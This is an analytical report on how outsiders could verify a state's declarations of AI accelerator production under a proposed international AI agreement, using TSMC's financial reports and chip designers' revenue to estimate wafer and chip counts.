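# Cross-checking chipmakers' production declarations against public and commercial data

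## What chipmakers would declare and what outsiders can check

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. The largest AI models need many thousands of these chips, so several groups of researchers have proposed tracking them under an international agreement on AI, starting at the factories. A natural first step is a declaration, which is a state's formal statement of what its chip factories produced in a given period. Other states would then want to check whether it was true.

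Inspectors inside the factories could answer much of that question. But a state may delay them or admit them to only some buildings, and a government that distrusts its rival will want its own figure to compare with the declared one. Outsiders can base such a figure on chip companies' published accounts, analysts' shipment estimates, customs records of exports, and chips they buy and take apart. How useful these sources are depends on what the state is declaring, which in turn depends on how companies make the chips.

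### From wafer to accelerator

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the largest designers of AI chips. Most of them send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group updated in November 2026, traces nearly all of the world's supply to one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind its chip estimates, Broadcom handles the physical design of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and places the orders with TSMC, so Google in effect buys its own chip from Broadcom.

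The foundry works on wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many copies of the same circuit. Printing the finest patterns takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. After months of processing, each copy becomes an individual chip, called a die. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put TSMC's share of the most advanced processor dies at around 90 percent. They thought only two or three plants could run the five-nanometer process behind most AI chips of the time.

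To become an AI chip, a die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, which is the most expensive part of the finished product. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which uses its advanced packaging process, CoWoS, to join them with processor dies in a single package. Most people use "chip" to mean a package that has passed its tests.

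The chips are then assembled into larger products. Nvidia combines two of its Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor to form a "superchip", and its most common Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs. Dell, Supermicro and other firms build many of the servers. Most of Nvidia's output goes to outside buyers, while Google has kept most TPUs for its own data centers. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now has its Ascend chips made through a largely separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that this chain produced roughly 6 percent of the AI chips made in 2025.

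### One quarter, several totals

A state could count its output at any of these stages, and the totals would differ even if every count were accurate. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI records the same shipments as three million GPUs. The count would be 1.5 million if Nvidia had sold them all as superchips, or about 42,000 if it had sold them all as racks.

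A hypothetical plant shows how the gaps arise. Suppose it starts 10,000 wafers in a quarter, each with room for 60 dies. Four in five dies work, each package uses two working dies, and 95 percent of packages pass their final test. Suppose also that the plant finishes everything within the same quarter.

| Unit of the declaration | Total for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 |
| Dies, working or not | 600,000 |
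| Working dies | 480,000 |
| Packages | 240,000 |
| Accelerators that pass the final test | 228,000 |

Wafers are the easiest unit to compare with the size of a factory, since the industry states capacity in wafers per month. But a wafer count alone doesn't show which chips were made, and TSMC also makes smartphone chips. The number of finished accelerators matters most for an agreement, but it depends on two loss rates that the manufacturer knows and outsiders mostly don't. If the plant's owner reported a yield of 70 percent when it was really 80, it could hide 60,000 working dies, enough for another 28,500 accelerators, and the rest of the declaration could still look plausible. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses a similar problem for chips already in use by counting a broken or defective chip as working until the agreement's technical body has arranged certification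 of its destruction. A production declaration would need a similar rule for rejected dies. It would also be more useful if it gave figures for several production stages, because those figures would have to be consistent with each other.

Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues define the unit using 16-bit operations instead. The choice hardly matters for most chips, because halving the bit width usually doubles the speed, but treaty negotiators would have to pick one definition. They would also have to decide when a chip counts as produced. Epoch AI tries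 to count chips on delivery, but a factory may well hold finished chips that it has not yet delivered.

### Correctness and completeness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that verifiers check whether a state's declarations are correct, meaning that the declared figures are accurate, and complete, meaning that the state has declared everything it should have. The proposal concerns declarations about who owns large computing clusters and how the owners use them, but the distinction also applies to factories.

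Suppose a state reports that a declared plant made 200,000 accelerators when it made 228,000. Memory makers supplied HBM for all 228,000 and customers paid for all of them, so the plant's purchases and sales are too large for its declared output. An outsider can look for this mismatch in the accounts of companies whose names are already known.

If a state hides a production line, the accounts of its declared plants still balance, because those plants made what the state said they made. Evidence of the omission would come from lithography machines, memory or materials that went to a buyer with no declared plant, or from the building itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list satellite images among the ways to detect the construction of chip factories. Chips of unknown origin may also turn up, but they don't prove that a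 hidden line exists, because they may have come from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025.

A state could also declare every wafer but lie about what was on it, for example by reporting AI accelerators as gaming processors. The declared total would be correct and consistent with the plant's capacity and wafer purchases, and only the product category would be false. Large amounts of HBM, advanced packaging and a price far above that of a gaming card would reveal the accelerators. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell a chip's function from its outside, which makes chip production harder to monitor than missile production, where inspectors under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. They also think that current AI chips are easy to recognize by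 their memory and their specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, but checking these features would require opening the package. Honest disagreements about how to classify a chip will be harder to resolve because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the same draft, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state with something to hide will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Company accounts help mainly to detect understated totals. They would do little to reveal a hidden production line that bought nothing from the companies whose accounts are checked.

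### Who has proposed this, and what outside data would do

The most detailed text is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose technical body would carry out the checks. Each state would register the location, type and quantity of chips in every AI cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft goes beyond declarations for factories by having the technical body coordinate monitoring of HBM production and of processor fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop wherever monitoring was not feasible. The draft leaves the monitoring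 methods to an annex that does not yet exist.

The MIRI draft uses outside data mostly to find chips that already exist. Authorities would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors and compare them with what owners had reported, while international inspectors checked samples. These records are private, so the plan assumes a government willing to compel companies to hand them over. Scher and colleagues do not expect Taiwan to join as an ordinary party, and suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world's most important production declaration might therefore come from a government outside the agreement.

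Scher and Thiergart had outlined parts of this a year earlier: a registry of production facilities, records of each transfer along the supply chain, and inspections to confirm that factories have the capacity they claim. They considered new chips manageable because fewer than 20 facilities made the most advanced ones, but said public estimates of the existing stock were often very uncertain.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives outside data a more active role. Five of its ten methods need little or no consent from the suspected state, including customs data and financial intelligence. A government might notice a surge in imports of AI chips beyond what a region's declared data centers could use, or banks might flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could evade financial checks by paying through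 shell companies, and customs checks by making the chips at home. Domestic production is a central problem for checking production declarations, because the states whose declarations matter are the ones that make their own chips. Customs records can still help, but analysts have to look more for imports of machines, memory and materials than for finished chips. Wasil and colleagues rely on inspections to learn how many chips a factory makes, and these need the state's permission.

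Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, are the most skeptical. They would rely mainly on security features in chips, devices attached to chips, and information from whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They would also follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They include financial audits, documents from data-center suppliers and open-source information only among 15 supplements, which they judge too narrow or clearly possible to evade. That is a fair verdict on any one of these sources. But they acknowledge that evasion is risky, because forging a company's books takes accomplices, each of whom might talk, and an attempt to escape a weak check can set off a stronger one.

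None of these papers proposes verifying a production declaration with outside data alone, or works out how close such data could come to doing so.

### How many chips there are to count

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips in all, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing power. The total was growing fast: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. For the last quarter of that year, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart from a data-visualization site, gives these shipments in H100-equivalents:

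| Designer | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 |
| Google | 976,000 |
| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |

They add up to about 4.5 million. The latest figure for 2026 is a growth rate. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that rate held after the end of 2025, sales would reach around 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, but this extrapolation could be high. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July.

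Growth at this pace makes it harder to choose a unit. If finished chips leave the packaging line three months after their wafers leave the foundry, output in H100-equivalents will differ by about 25% between the two points, even if nobody is hiding anything.

The estimates are also imprecise. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. For Google's 976,000, such an interval would run from about 650,000 to nearly 1.5 million. The quantities that worry treaty drafters are far smaller. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s would take 1.2 days to complete the largest training run their draft would permit. That many chips is about 0.2 percent of one quarter's world output.

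### What makes a source independent

A source is independent of the declaring state to the extent that the state could not have altered it alone. The best records come from a second party in another country that had its own reasons for keeping them. When SK Hynix sells memory to a packaging line in Taiwan, it records the sale in its own books in Korea, and a false declaration by Taiwan would not change that record. ASML likewise records the machines it sells, and American customers record what they pay for finished chips. TSMC's accounts are less independent because Taiwan's government has jurisdiction over the company, although TSMC prepares them for investors and would run a legal risk by falsifying them.

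Several estimates may also share one origin. If a bank's analyst, a newspaper and a database all repeat a remark by one supplier, they count as one piece of evidence, and if the remark came from the chipmaker itself, they provide no independent check on the chipmaker. Epoch AI's figures draw on different kinds of sources. It estimates Google's purchases largely from what Broadcom tells investors, while its count of Amazon's chips relies on a disclosure by Amazon. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Huawei's separate supply chain gives those analysts less evidence, because the export controls that cut the company off from foreign suppliers also left fewer foreign firms recording sales to it.

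## What TSMC's monthly and quarterly reports reveal about AI chip output

TSMC has to publish a lot about its business because its shares trade in Taipei and New York, but it does not publish how many AI chips it makes. Outsiders can use its accounts to estimate how many advanced wafers it ships, though most of those wafers become phone chips and other products.

### What TSMC publishes

Companies listed in Taiwan announce provisional revenue on the 10th of every month (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). In its September announcement, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of 514.81 billion Taiwan dollars (NT$) for August, up 53.3 percent from a year earlier. The announcement gave totals and growth rates but nothing about products, customers or manufacturing processes.

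Each quarter TSMC adds a breakdown of its revenue by process, the generation of technology used to make a chip. Processes are named in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. The main AI chips of 2024 and 2025 used either the 3 nm family or the 5 nm family, which includes a variant sold as 4 nm. TSMC also divides its revenue by "platform", its word for a type of end product.

The table shows the latest figures. The monthly total comes from 黃's *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (2026), and the wafer count comes from Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026). The rest come from the October earnings call, which 张 transcribed in *台积电法说会* (2026).

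| Item | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | NT$586.9 billion in October 2026 | Products, processes, prices |
| Share of wafer revenue by process | Third quarter of 2026: 2 nm 8%, 3 nm 33%, 5 nm 28%, 7 nm 10% | Number of wafers, price per wafer |
| Share of revenue by platform | Third quarter of 2026: high-performance computing 68%, smartphones 21% | AI accelerators as a separate item |
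| Wafer shipments | 15.94 million in the year to March 2026 | Processes |
| Inventory | 82 days in the third quarter of 2026 | Products, stage of production |
| Capital spending | $13.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Individual factories, packaging as a separate item |

TSMC's annual report also gives a capacity figure for the whole company, which, like the shipment total, combines old and new processes.

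TSMC's high-performance computing category includes ordinary processors and networking chips as well as AI accelerators. During TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, an analyst asked how demand was divided between accelerators and ordinary processors. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave no figure, but said that both use the same leading-edge technologies and that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers between them. If TSMC moved wafers from server processors to accelerators on the same process, the process and platform shares might not change.

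Managers sometimes discuss AI accelerators separately, usually by forecasting how fast revenue from them will grow. According to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Wei thought growth would be slightly better than the earlier forecast of about 45 percent a year. In January 2026 TSMC raised the forecast to roughly 55 to 60 percent a year over five years. Asked for an update in July, Wei said only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger". He left open whether the category includes the processors that run AI agents. These long-run revenue forecasts can't show how many chips TSMC made in a particular quarter.

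The accounts look reliable. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) states that the monthly figures are unaudited, but those for July, August and September 2026 add up to the NT$1,494.24 billion that TSMC later reported for the quarter. Its auditors also review the quarterly accounts, as Deloitte's *Independent Auditors' Review Report* (2026) shows for the first quarter, although a review is less thorough than an audit.

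A bigger difficulty for verification is that TSMC's published figures combine its factories in Taiwan with those abroad. Taiwan's declaration would not cover wafers made in Arizona, where TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in total. Anyone comparing the declaration with the accounts would first have to estimate how much each country produced.

### From revenue to wafers

The basic conversion is a single division:

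wafers shipped = revenue from a process ÷ average price per wafer

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the parts used to make AI chips, applies this method to TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm processes, including for the fourth quarter of 2025.

TSMC's total revenue that quarter was $33.7 billion, and 3 nm wafers brought in 28 percent of its wafer revenue. Total revenue also includes packaging and other services. Epoch AI puts 3 nm revenue at $8.01 billion, which implies wafer revenue of about $28.6 billion, or 85 percent of the total. An analyst who applied the 28 percent to total revenue would overestimate the number of 3 nm wafers by 18 percent.

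TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. Epoch AI's central estimate for a 3 nm wafer is $20,000, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. At $20,000 per wafer, $8.01 billion in 3 nm revenue implies that TSMC shipped about 400,000 wafers. It would have shipped 364,000 at the highest price and 471,000 at the lowest. Rounding adds an uncertainty of about 7,000 wafers either way, because a published revenue share of 28 percent could be anything from 27.5 to 28.5 percent.

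To estimate world supply, Epoch AI then divides by TSMC's share of the most advanced capacity, which it takes to be 90 percent, with a range of 85 to 95. For 400,000 wafers, this gives about 445,000. A check on Taiwan's declaration would not need this step.

TSMC's total wafer shipments do little to narrow the range. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts shipments in the same quarter at 3.96 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers. On Epoch AI's estimates, 3 nm and 5 nm wafers made up only a quarter of that number, though they earned 63 percent of the wafer revenue. The high and low estimates for 3 nm differ by 107,000 wafers, less than 3 percent of the total, so a small error in the estimate for older processes would offset the difference.

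Epoch AI compared its 3 nm counts with those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The last column below is TSMC's 3 nm revenue divided by SemiAnalysis's count, which gives the average price if that count is right.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
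| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is 4 to 13 percent higher in every quarter and 8 percent higher over the year. Random errors would probably have gone both ways, so the most likely explanation is that the $20,000 price is too low. Epoch AI suggests something similar. It uses one price for the whole year, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and 3 nm variants. In two quarters, the implied price is above the top of its range.

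The two counts differ by 8 percent, which is small for estimates of a figure that TSMC does not disclose, but they may not be independent. If SemiAnalysis also started from TSMC's revenue, the comparison tests only the price assumptions behind the two counts.

The same steps give a rough figure for the third quarter of 2026, when TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion. If wafers still brought in 85 percent of that, 3 nm wafers earned about $13.1 billion. At $20,000 each, TSMC would have shipped 655,000 of them, 64 percent more than three quarters earlier. That is a large increase, given that the first of the additional 3 nm factories TSMC has announced will not start production until 2027. Existing factories may have produced more, partly with machines converted from 5 nm, or TSMC may have raised its prices. Its accounts don't separate volume from price. Estimating output now also requires a price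 for a third advanced process, 2 nm, whose share of wafer revenue rose from 3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 percent in the third.

### AI chips use few of the wafers

Even an exact count of TSMC's wafers would not show how many were used for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, up from 7 percent in 2024. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. Epoch AI estimated the AI share from chip sales, die sizes and typical yields because it could not get the figure from TSMC's accounts.

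Epoch AI's central estimate is that TSMC shipped roughly 976,000 wafers on the 3 nm and 5 nm processes in the fourth quarter of 2025. If AI chips used their average share for the year, they took just under 100,000 of those wafers. Uncertainty about the price of a 3 nm wafer alone makes the total uncertain by 107,000 wafers. If the 5 nm price is also uncertain and both prices are wrong in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 895,000 to 1.1 million, a range about twice as large as the estimated number of wafers used for AI chips.

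If Taiwan declared a fifth fewer AI wafers than TSMC made that quarter, the shortfall would be about 20,000 wafers, or 2 percent of the advanced wafers shipped. An outsider who overestimated the average wafer price by 2 percent, or $400 on a 3 nm wafer, would miss the shortfall completely.

The wafer count sets a ceiling on AI output, but in 2025 that ceiling was about ten times actual output. The gap is probably smaller in 2026, since sales of AI chips have kept growing quickly. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity would give a much tighter limit, because the same four designers used about 87 percent of it in 2025, but TSMC does not disclose it. In the autumn of 2025 the company said only that advanced packaging was approaching 10 percent of its revenue.

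### Monthly revenue is early but mixed

Monthly revenue is the earliest official figure on TSMC's business. TSMC published its October 2026 revenue on November 10, but it usually doesn't report each process's share of fourth-quarter revenue until mid-January. Until then, an analyst has to assume the shares have not changed much.

October's revenue was about $18.5 billion at TSMC's planning rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. Assuming 3 nm kept its third-quarter share of 33 percent and wafers again made up 85 percent of revenue, the conversion gives 259,000 wafers for the month. But the 3 nm share had risen by three percentage points in the previous quarter. Another change of that size, up or down, would move the estimate by 24,000 wafers, about three-quarters of what AI chips used in an average month at the end of 2025.

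October's revenue was 14.7 percent higher than September's, which 黃 attributes to both the new iPhone season and demand for AI chips. The published total does not show how much came from each. Other monthly changes are hard to connect with production at all. Revenue fell 21 percent from January to February 2026, then rose 31 percent in March. Chip factories run around the clock, so output probably changed much less, and the timing of TSMC's wafer shipments probably explains much of the swing.

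Exchange rates also distort the figures, because TSMC reports monthly revenue in Taiwan dollars but earns most of it in US dollars. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives revenue growth for the third quarter of 2026 as 50.9 percent in Taiwan dollars and 41.2 percent in US dollars. The currency had moved the other way in the fourth quarter of 2025, when revenue grew 20.5 percent in Taiwan dollars and 25.5 percent in US dollars, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturing*. Analysts can correct for this fairly well by using the month's average exchange rate.

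They can't correct as easily for prices and product mix. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue in US dollars rose by 1.9 percent from the previous quarter while it shipped 3 percent fewer wafers, so it earned about 5 percent more per wafer. heise online takes the results as a sign of rising chip prices. That may be right, but the 3 nm share of wafer revenue also rose from 23 to 28 percent that quarter. Selling more of the expensive wafers raises the average even if no customer pays a higher price.

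Revenue also lags behind production. A wafer that is still in the factory counts as inventory, which TSMC reports in days. Inventory rose by seven days to 87 in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because the company was starting up 2 nm production, and fell to 82 in the third as shipments increased. Seven days of inventory is worth about $1 billion at the production cost implied by the second-quarter accounts, but TSMC does not break inventory down by product. Epoch AI estimates that the finished accelerator reaches a customer about ten weeks after the wafer ships. Most wafer revenue from one quarter therefore corresponds to accelerators delivered in the next, and a comparison with a declaration would have to allow for that.

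### What capital spending says about later output

Capital spending pays for buildings and machines, so it is mainly evidence about future capacity. In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. It raised the budget to $60 billion to $64 billion in July and kept it there in October.

The budget rose 15 percent at the midpoints, but the amount of equipment it would buy rose by less, because Wei gave higher machine prices as one of two reasons for the increase, along with rising demand. He did not say how much higher prices were. If machines cost 5 percent more than TSMC had expected in January, the new budget would buy only about 9 percent more of them.

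TSMC said in July that 70 to 80 percent of the budget was for advanced processes and about 10 percent for specialty ones. The remaining 10 to 20 percent, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, was for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how much was for packaging alone, Wei answered that TSMC moves money to wherever it has a bottleneck, and that it had recently needed more testing machines. Without a packaging figure, AI chip output is harder to forecast, because Wei also said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Extra wafer capacity would not have produced many more accelerators until packaging caught up.

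New factories take time to affect output. 张's transcript of the October call gives these dates for the 3 nm factories that TSMC is adding:

| Factory | Status in October 2026 | Expected start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, already planned | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, newly announced | Decision to build | First half of 2028 |
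| Japan, second factory | On schedule | 2028 |

In Arizona, volume production will begin roughly a year after the machines are installed. In Tainan, the extra factory will produce its first output about a year and a half after it was announced. Much of TSMC's 2026 spending on new factories will therefore show up in production only in 2027 or 2028. This delay gives verifiers some advance warning. It also gives outsiders good reason to doubt a state that attributes a sudden jump in declared output to a factory that had no machines six months earlier.

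Capacity for a particular product can grow much faster than that. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm, shifting work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, and getting more wafers out of the machines it already has. None of this requires a new building, and its cost is hard to pick out in a $60 billion budget.

The budget also doesn't show what the new factories will make. Wei told an analyst that the spending was all related to AI, but TSMC attributes demand for its 2 nm process to smartphones as well as to AI and other high-performance computing, and the same factories can supply all of them.

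Capital spending is more useful for checking whether TSMC has left an entire factory out of its reports. In July the company announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei thought would pay for at least four more factories, including packaging plants. That comes to at most $25 billion each, or about 40 percent of the 2026 budget. TSMC would struggle to keep a project of that size out of its accounts, even if it spread the cost over several years. But a factory that a government or another company paid for would not appear in those accounts.

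## Turning chip designers' sales revenue into chip counts

TSMC's accounts combine AI chips with phone processors and its other products, while companies that design AI chips have a narrower business. In *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, Blackwood (2026) calculates that data centers brought in about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in October 2026. An analyst who knows roughly what Nvidia charges for each chip can estimate how many it sold.

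The calculation for each product is:

units sold = chip revenue × product's share of that revenue ÷ average selling price

Adding up the chip counts for each product gives the designer's total. Revenue comes from the company's accounts. The products' shares of revenue mostly come from managers' remarks to investors, and the prices from press reports and analysts.

The chip count depends on whether the shares refer to revenue or to units. Suppose a company earns $1 billion from two chips, priced at $10,000 and $40,000. If each brings in half the revenue, the company sold 50,000 of the first and 12,500 of the second, for a total of 62,500. If each makes up half the units, the average price is $25,000 and the total is 40,000.

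### Nvidia's GPUs

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which covers GPUs, ordinary processors and some software and cloud services. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* reports compute revenue of $43.03 billion for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025. Networking equipment brought in another $8.19 billion, so using all data center revenue would overestimate the number of GPUs by 19 percent.

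The next step is to subtract software and cloud services, which Epoch AI estimates at 1 to 4 percent of compute revenue. Subtracting 3 percent leaves $41.7 billion. Complete servers are harder to adjust for. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server is priced 38 percent above its GPUs, but other companies assemble most servers, and some of the extra parts count as networking. Epoch AI therefore raises its GPU price ranges, which also lowers the chip count, instead of subtracting a fixed amount for servers.

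Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales by chip. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* quotes its finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that Blackwell Ultra, or B300, was now the leading product, and that sales of the H20, a weaker chip for China, were insignificant. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 brought in two-thirds of Blackwell revenue and the B200 most of the rest. Its figures for October imply that the older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, accounted for about 5 percent of GPU revenue. With those shares, the quarter looks like this:

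| Chip | Revenue | Epoch AI's price range | Middle price | GPUs sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $22,000–$30,000 | $25,600 | 82,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–$42,000 | $37,200 | 355,000 |
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $38,000–$49,000 | $43,200 | 612,000 |

The total is about 1.05 million GPUs. It would be 1.19 million if every price were at the bottom of its range and 924,000 if every price were at the top.

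The split of revenue between the two Blackwell chips has little effect on the chip count, because their prices are close. If each had brought in half of Blackwell revenue, the total count would rise by only 2 percent. A mistake about the H20's share of revenue would change the count much more, because the H20 sold for around $11,400 in 2025, far less than the B300. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the B300 to the H20 would add about 65,000 chips.

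The price evidence is uneven. For Hopper, Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia earned $100 billion from four million GPUs outside China, an average of $25,000 each. For the B200, Epoch AI works mainly from the price of a 72-GPU rack. SemiAnalysis estimates $3.2 million to $3.5 million per rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. After allowing for networking and parts that other companies supply, Epoch AI arrives at $35,000 to $40,000. It then widens the range to $33,000–$42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

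A declaration for October to December would not match Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end in late January, April, July and October. The simplest fix is to assume that sales were even within each fiscal quarter and divide them by days. The last calendar quarter of 2025 contains 26 of the 91 days in the fiscal quarter above and 66 of the 91 days in the next one, when compute revenue was $51.33 billion:

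$43.03 billion × 26/91 + $51.33 billion × 66/91 = $49.5 billion

Using the later fiscal quarter unadjusted would overstate revenue by almost 4 percent.

The first step of the method has become harder in 2026. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that it would divide data center revenue by type of customer, and its new revenue table no longer separates compute from networking. Managers still gave the split on a call that month, about $60 billion for compute and $15 billion for networking, according to a transcript on the brokerage site Futu. In the prepared remarks on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress gave only a growth rate for networking, 18 percent. Data center revenue grew at the same rate, so networking's share was probably still about 20 percent.

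Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Subtracting 20 percent for networking and 3 percent of the remainder for software leaves $83.5 billion. Kress had forecast that Rubin, the next generation, would bring in about a fifth of data center revenue. If the rest came from B300s at the 2025 price, Nvidia sold 1.55 million of them. As Blackwood notes, Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its Rubin systems. Rubin would add 334,000 chips at $50,000 per GPU, or 209,000 at $80,000. The total would therefore be between 1.76 million and 1.88 million, a narrow range only because Rubin is still a small part of sales.

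Prices of existing products are changing too. Kress said that memory had become much more expensive and that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins early in 2027. Analysts who keep using the old prices after that will overcount chips.

### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys or what it pays for them. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates the price from what a TPU costs to make.

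Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. This included networking chips, but managers said custom accelerators made up about 65 percent of AI chip revenue in the third quarter. If that share held all year, accelerators brought in about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about 90 percent of this to Google, which gives about $11.7 billion.

Google's share is the weakest figure so far. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the roughly $987 million that Meta, Broadcom's other main accelerator customer, reported spending with Broadcom. Meta disclosed the amount because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. For 2025, Epoch AI relies partly on analysts and partly on the growth of Google's capital spending. If TPU purchases grew equally fast, Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion, but $13 billion would leave no accelerator revenue from Meta. The share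 will also need a new definition, because Broadcom and Google have decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, and a production count has to include those chips too.

To estimate the price, Epoch AI draws up a bill of materials, which itemizes the estimated cost of making a chip. It covers the processor die, the HBM, the packaging, and smaller costs such as the circuit board and testing. The die cost depends on wafer price, die size and yield. Epoch AI's wafer counts for TSMC also depend on wafer prices, so the two estimates can share an error. If the assumed wafer price is too low, the estimates of TSMC's wafer shipments and Google's TPU purchases will both be too high, and agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is correct.

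Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after manufacturing costs, turns cost into price:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI assumes a margin of about 60 percent on Broadcom's custom chips, with a range of 50 to 65. It bases this mostly on what Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has told investors. Early in 2024 he said that margins on custom chips could match the company's overall margin, then around 75 percent. In 2025 Broadcom said they were lower. When an analyst suggested 45 to 50 percent in 2026, Tan rejected the figure, which Epoch AI takes to imply a margin of 60 to 65 percent. The bank UBS estimates 55 percent.

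Most of the TPUs that Google bought in 2025 were probably v6e chips, which Epoch AI estimates cost $1,600 to $1,900 to make. If Google had spent the whole $11.7 billion on v6e chips with a manufacturing cost of $1,750, the count would depend on the margin as follows:

| Broadcom's margin | Price per chip | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,500 | 3.34 million |
| 55% | $3,889 | 3.01 million |
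| 60% | $4,375 | 2.67 million |
| 65% | $5,000 | 2.34 million |

Raising the margin from 50 to 65 percent lowers the count by a million chips, or 30 percent. Because the count is proportional to one minus the margin, each extra percentage point lowers it by a larger percentage as the margin rises, from 2 percent at a margin of 50 percent to almost 3 percent at 65.

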